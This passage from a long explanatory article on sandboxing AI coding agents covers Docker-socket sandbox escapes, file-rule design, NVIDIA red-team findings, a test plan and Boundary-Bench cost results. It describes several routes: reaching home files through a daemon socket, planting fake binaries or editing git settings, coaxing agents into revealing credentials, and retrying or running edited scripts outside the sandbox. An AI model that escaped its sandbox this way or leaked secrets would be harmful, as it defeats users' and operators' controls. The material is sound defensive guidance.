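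Docker Desktop, which many developers install to run containers on their own computers, includes a daemon (a background service) that can reach the user's home directory. Cursor, Codex and Gemini CLI all used Seatbelt profiles that deny by default, which closed the route that had worked on Antigravity. But Lisichkin (2026), in *The Week of Sandbox Escapes Day 2*, found that if network access was on, code in all three sandboxes could still reach the user's files by sending requests to the daemon. The daemon opened the files with its own permissions, so the sandbox's file rules didn't apply.

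Programs send such requests through a socket, a connection point for exchanging messages on the same computer. macOS treats connecting to a socket as a network operation, so file path restrictions don't block it, even though a socket can have a path like a file's. A user who turned on network access to download a library could therefore also expose the files in the home directory.

Cursor rated the problem as high severity and fixed it. NIST's *CVE-2026-73218 Detail* (2026) gives it a score of 7.7 and lists version 3.0.0 as the first safe version. OpenAI agreed that the behaviour was unintended and paid for the report, but declined to request a CVE entry because the problem depended on the user's configuration. It told Lisichkin that Codex's network proxy refuses access to sockets unless the user's profile lists them. According to OpenAI's documentation, however, the proxy is off by default,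 and network access is unrestricted without it. A user who turns on network access but not the proxy may therefore lack the protection OpenAI cited.

Docker commands don't work in Claude Code's sandbox, so Anthropic suggests running them outside it, where they have the user's full permissions. Anthropic also warns that letting the sandbox connect to Docker's socket effectively gives it access to the host. On Linux, Claude Code needs an optional filter to block sockets, so users there should check that it is installed.

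Another solution is to give the agent its own Docker service. Docker's sandbox product puts each agent in a small virtual machine with a separate Docker service inside, and Docker says the agent has no direct path to the host's service. The sandbox still has some connections to the host. For example, it can use the host's SSH agent, a service that holds the user's keys, to sign login requests. Code inside the sandbox can't copy a key this way, but it may be able to log in to another computer while the connection is available.

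Lisichkin argues that a sandbox sharing the host's kernel is the wrong design for agents, because escaping it is only a matter of effort. A virtual machine would have kept Docker's service out of reach, but it would not have solved the problem of workspace settings, because an editor on the host could still run whatever the agent wrote in a shared project folder. A virtual machine's protection also depends on what the operator connects to it. Claude Cowork's virtual machine, for example, had the Mac's whole disk mounted inside it.

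| Harm | Control that addresses it | What the control leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Code sends permitted data to an outsider | Block outgoing traffic, including name lookups, except to approved destinations; keep secrets out of the sandbox | Leaks through an approved destination |
| Code tampers with files it may change | Keep originals read-only or under version control; stop background processes; review changes | Changes that the reviewer overlooks |
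| A program outside runs what the code wrote | Block the agent from writing hooks, tasks and settings; run helper programs under the same restrictions | Project code that the user runs without checking it |
| A service outside acts on the code's request | Refuse connections to local services unless the user lists them, or provide a separate service in a virtual machine | Misuse of the services that the user allows |

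## How should a file restriction be written and tested, and what does it cost?

A developer should decide what to leave out of the sandbox before writing any rules, and have the operating system enforce the rules that are still needed. The developer should then test those rules, because a mistake in a deny rule often causes no visible symptom.

### Writing the rules

Suppose Anna wants a local agent to work on her website in `/home/anna/shop`. She could set up the restriction in this order:

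1. List the files and other secrets that need protection, and note whether the danger is reading, writing or both.
2. Remove as many of them as possible from the environment.
3. Allow the workspace and the system files that the job requires, and deny everything else.
4. Have the operating system enforce these rules, and refuse to run commands if it can't.
5. Make configuration files inside the workspace read-only.
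6. Keep the file tool's own check, so that the model gets a clear error message.

The list should include more than key files. NVIDIA's *Four Ways to Deploy More Secure AI Agents*, which covers six months of tests on AI agents, reports access tokens in Git repositories, `.env` files, command histories and environment variables. A file rule doesn't cover environment variables, so Anna has to protect those separately.

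For secrets that the agent needs, NVIDIA recommends a secrets manager, a program that stores secrets and releases them only to the process that needs them. The agent should get at most a short-lived token for one task, revoked afterwards. NVIDIA's *NemoClaw Security Posture and Control Trade-Offs* describes a sandboxing product that keeps model providers' keys outside the sandbox. The product uses placeholders for some services, much like Claude Code's masking. Claude Code can also remove chosen environment variables before it runs a sandboxed command.

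For the third step, OpenAI publishes an example profile for Codex that confines file access to the workspace. Applied to Anna's project, with a rule for `.env` from another of the company's examples, it looks like this:

| Location | Access |
|---|---|
| The whole disk | None |
| System files that common tools need, such as those in `/usr/bin` | Read |
| `/home/anna/shop` | Read and write |
| `.git` and `.codex` inside the project | Read |
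| Any `.env` file inside the project | None |
| Temporary directories | None |

Rules for narrower paths override the rule for the whole disk. Some programs will fail without a temporary directory, so Anna may have to restore access to one.

In Claude Code, she could deny reads in her home directory and then allow them again in the current directory (`.`). Anthropic points out that this works only in the project's settings file. In her personal settings, the dot refers to `~/.claude`, so the agent couldn't read the project, though she would notice that mistake quickly.

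On macOS, Codex refuses to run a command if the system can't enforce the selected profile, and on Linux and Windows it refuses profiles that it can't support. Claude Code can fall back to running commands without a sandbox, so Anna should turn on the settings that prevent this. NemoClaw fixes the file rules when it creates a sandbox, so an agent can't persuade a tired operator to approve wider file access mid-job. An operator can still change the network rules while the sandbox is running.

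Configuration files need their own rule because they are inside the directory that the agent is allowed to change. Claude Code's list of protected files includes files that would turn the top of the workspace into a Git data directory. Protecting them blocks one form of the Git settings attack that Pillar Security used against Cursor.

The file tool's check is no longer the main protection at this point, but it can return a more useful error message than the kernel. A script that tries to save a file in the wrong place may get only the message "Read-only file system". The file tool's message can include the rule that blocked the request and a suggested directory where the model may write.

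### Why NVIDIA puts writes before reads

NVIDIA's AI Red Team, a group that attacks AI systems to find their weaknesses, published guidance on sandboxing agents in January 2026. It requires three controls:

- blocking network connections except to known destinations;
- blocking writes outside the workspace;
- blocking writes to configuration files, wherever they are.

The team recommends blocking reads outside the workspace but doesn't require it. This may seem odd, since stolen keys are one of the main dangers.

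The likely reason is that a single write can defeat the sandbox. If an agent puts a fake `python` program in `~/.local/bin`, the user may later run it with full permissions. An agent could also change an address in `~/.gitconfig` or `~/.curlrc`, the settings files for Git and curl, to redirect private data to an attacker. Reading a key does no damage until the key reaches someone else, which the network rule should prevent. NVIDIA doesn't make this argument in full, but it discusses the theft of SSH keys under network access. OpenAI's Codex also leaves most files readable but blocks network access by default.

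The network rule also depends on the write rule. Anthropic warns that an agent with too much write access could plant a back door in system resources and use it to get network access.

Blocking reads matters just as much when data can leave by a permitted route. NVIDIA's testers mostly examined agents used through a chat interface. Some held one person's credentials but answered anyone on the company's internal network. Even where network limits stopped the testers from sending data out directly, they could often extract credentials through the agent's replies. They gave the agent ordinary-looking jobs that caused errors, then pretended to discover that the errors involved secrets and got it to show them.

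A network rule doesn't stop the agent from revealing a file's contents in its reply, because the reply is the product's normal output. Blocking reads outside the allowed paths should be mandatory if the person who receives the replies isn't entitled to see every file the agent can read, if the agent can reach a broad website such as GitHub, or if the company's files must not go to the model's provider. The case is weaker for a developer who owns the files, keeps the network closed, and is the only person reading the replies.

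NVIDIA's own agent runtime, OpenShell, is stricter than the required list. It uses Landlock to confine an agent to declared paths, and the company presents this as a defence against stolen credentials. The January guidance also suggests four tiers of rules that go further than its required list:

1. The organisation denies access to critical files outside the workspace, and users can't override this.
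2. The agent may read and write in the workspace without asking, except for configuration files.
3. Specific exceptions allow what a job needs, such as reading one key for GitLab, a service that hosts code.
4. The sandbox denies everything else unless the user approves the individual request.

Under the last tier, the agent needs approval to read any unlisted file outside the workspace. An organisation that adopts the tiers therefore gets the read protection that the team only recommends. But if the first tier denies the whole `.ssh` directory, a user's exception for the GitLab key won't work.

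### A test with 72 forbidden requests

Anna can test her rules with marker files, which are harmless files that each contain a unique random string. She shouldn't use real keys, because a failed test could send them to the model's provider in the command's output.

A small plan could vary four things:

| What varies | Choices | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Target file | A marker elsewhere in the home directory; one in the sibling directory `/home/anna/shop-old`; one in the project with a name that the rules deny | 3 |
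| Way of naming it | Full path; path with an upward step; symbolic link to the file; symbolic link to its directory | 4 |
| Route | File tool; shell command; Python script that the shell starts | 3 |
| Operation | Read; write | 2 |

Every combination is a separate case, so the plan has 3 × 4 × 3 × 2 = 72 requests that must fail. If a policy deliberately allows reads outside the workspace, the 24 reads of the two outside files should succeed, and the other 48 requests must still fail.

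Huang and colleagues note that putting a marker outside the workspace isn't enough if a rule for system files still makes it readable. A marker in `/usr`, for example, could be readable even when the restriction is working correctly.

Anna also needs to test requests that must succeed, because a sandbox that breaks every command would refuse all 72 forbidden ones. Testing one ordinary project file with the same four ways of naming it, three routes and two operations gives 24 permitted cases.

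Finally, she should run the 72 forbidden requests with the sandbox and the deny rules off, on a spare machine or disposable virtual machine. All of them should succeed. If one fails, perhaps because its path contains a typing error, its failure inside the sandbox doesn't show that the restriction works. The three-case test in the survey of MCP servers uses the same logic. The whole plan takes 72 + 72 + 24 = 168 runs, and a script can reset the files between them.

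A read has failed if the marker's string doesn't appear in the output. For a write, Anna should check from outside the sandbox whether the marker has changed, since a tool can report an error after it has altered a file. After each write through a symbolic link, she should also check that the link still exists. Some programs save a file by replacing it, which can destroy the link and leave the target unchanged, so the next case would no longer test the link.

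The model has to make the test requests itself. Anthropic advises users to ask Claude to run test commands, because commands that a user types at Claude Code's own shell prompt usually run outside the sandbox. If Claude offers to retry a failed command without the sandbox, the user should decline. A model may also refuse to try or choose another tool. Neither counts as a pass, so Anna should check the log to confirm that the model made the intended request.

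If some forbidden requests succeed, the pattern can help to locate the fault:

| Requests that succeed | Number | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| All those from the shell and the script | 48 | Only the file tool applies the rule |
| All those from the script | 24 | A filter checks the text of commands, but the operating system enforces nothing |
| Reads of the two outside files, by every route | 24 | The policy restricts only writes |
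| File-tool requests that use a symbolic link | 12 | The tool doesn't resolve links |
| File-tool requests for the sibling directory | 8 | The tool compares characters instead of whole directory names |

Davidovich, Amar and colleagues (2026), in *Permission Denied*, ran automatic checks of this kind before each trial of Boundary-Bench, their test of coding agents under security restrictions. Their software checked that forbidden operations failed, permitted ones worked, and simple workarounds, such as starting one shell inside another, also failed. If a required check failed, the software discarded the sandbox and started a new one. A product could do the same each time it starts, which would catch a missing package or a forgotten setting before the agent runs anything.

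### What a pass means

If all 168 runs give the right result, the rules work for those requests with that product version, operating system and settings. Anna should repeat the test after an update, since Claude Code's file rules have changed in many versions.

The plan leaves out some names and routes. On a case-insensitive disk, changing the capitalization is a fifth way to name each file and adds 18 requests. An MCP server with its own file tool is a fourth route. With both, the plan grows to 3 × 5 × 4 × 2 = 120 forbidden requests. Anna should also test the creation of new files separately and search the workspace for hard links that existed before the sandbox started.

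Passing 72 tests doesn't give a failure rate either, because Anna chose the requests herself and many of them test the same piece of code. If she had picked them at random from everything an attacker might try, the chance of seeing no failures would be (1 − p)⁷², where p is the share of requests that would get through. That chance drops to 5% when p is about 4%, so she could be fairly confident that fewer than 4% of requests would succeed. Even a rate that low wouldn't rule out a successful attack, because an attacker looks for the one request that works.

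The plan also doesn't test for check-to-use races, kernel flaws, or harm that the rules allow, such as damage to workspace files.

### What Boundary-Bench measured

Davidovich and colleagues work at Accomplish AI, which funded the study and whose researchers also found the flaw in Claude Cowork. In August 2026, they reported how much security restrictions cost coding agents in success and money. They tested 12 pairs of a model and a harness, the program that lets the model run commands, such as Claude Code or Codex. Each pair attempted 89 command-line tasks three times at each of three levels of restriction:

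| Level | Administrator powers | Network | Where the agent may write | Average success on 82 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open | Yes | Open | Anywhere | 72.5% |
| Ordinary user | No | Open | Wherever that account may write | 66.9% |
| Strict | No, with further limits on privileges | 205 approved domains | The workspace, temporary directories and the agent's own directories | 65.1% |

The table covers the 82 tasks that Davidovich and colleagues showed were still solvable at the strict level. The benchmark's own solution still worked for 50 of them, and the researchers wrote new solutions for the other 32. Of the seven tasks left out of the table, six required the agent to write to a read-only location, for example to install a program in `/usr/local/bin`. The seventh needed a file from a blocked website.

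Across all 89 tasks, every pair's success rate was lower at the strict level than at the open one, by between 7.1 and 18.3 percentage points, and the average cost per task was between 16% and 167% higher. Grok 4.5's success rate fell the least, but its cost rose by far the most. Claude Sonnet 5's success rate fell the most, and its cost rose by 21%.

These losses can't be attributed to file rules alone, because the strict level also restricted the network and the agent's privileges. In the table, 5.6 of the 7.4 points are lost when the agent loses administrator powers, before the network and file rules apply. A local agent normally runs as an ordinary user, so the remaining 1.8 points better indicate what a developer would lose by adding such rules. Even that figure combines file, network and privilege limits, and it hides large differences between models. Between the ordinary-user and strict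 levels, Kimi K3's success on all 89 tasks fell from 60.3% to 54.7%, while GPT-5.6 Sol's rose slightly. With only three attempts per task, some of these differences may be chance.

File rules also seem to have been a small part of the problem. The 2,051 strict-level trials with complete records included 5,800 blocked actions, of which 5,250 involved the network and only 158 involved files. Agents often retried a blocked network address, but they never repeated a blocked file operation. These counts can understate the effect of file rules, though, since one refusal can rule out the obvious way to do a task.

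The agents rarely gave up. More often, they ran out of time or finished with a wrong solution. When they succeeded at the strict level, they used 26% more tokens, the units of text that providers charge for. The researchers ran two tasks 100 times each at the open level and 100 times each at the strict level with GPT-5.6 Luna. The median cost roughly tripled on both tasks, mostly because the agent built tools from source code or found substitute data when its first approach failed.

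Some of the measured loss came from the benchmark itself. In one task, many agents correctly built the database program SQLite in the workspace, but the original scoring program checked a different location and failed every attempt at the strict level. After the researchers corrected the scoring, 80.6% passed. In a statistics task, nearly all the agents calculated the right answers, but each had installed the required software where a new session couldn't find it. Naming a shared, writable installation directory in the instructions might have prevented this, although the study didn't test that.

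Boundary-Bench left all files readable except those protected by ordinary permissions, so it doesn't show how blocking reads outside the workspace would affect agents' work. NVIDIA recommends that control but does not require it. Boundary-Bench measured how its restrictions affected the agents' work and did not test how well they stopped attacks.

### Keeping the cost down

Before giving tasks to an agent, a company can identify many of those that strict file rules would make harder. In Boundary-Bench, average success fell from 70.3% to 54.5% on the 32 tasks whose original solution no longer worked under the strict rules, but only from 73.8% to 71.8% on the 50 tasks whose solution still worked. A developer could run the project's usual build and test commands under the new rules, with outside reads blocked as well. If a command fails, the developer can install the missing tool in advance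 or allow access to one more directory.

Exceptions can weaken a sandbox more than necessary. According to Anthropic, Docker and some database clients fail in Claude Code's sandbox, and users can exclude such tools from it. If an excluded command runs a script in the workspace, Claude can edit the script and then run it outside the sandbox. When a tool needs only one extra directory or website, allowing access to that is safer than excluding the tool.

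Sandboxing also saves work. Anthropic reports that it reduced permission prompts by 84% in internal use. Anthropic was measuring its own product, but a large reduction is plausible because Claude Code can run sandboxed commands without a permission prompt. Fewer prompts may also improve security, since people are more likely to read each one.
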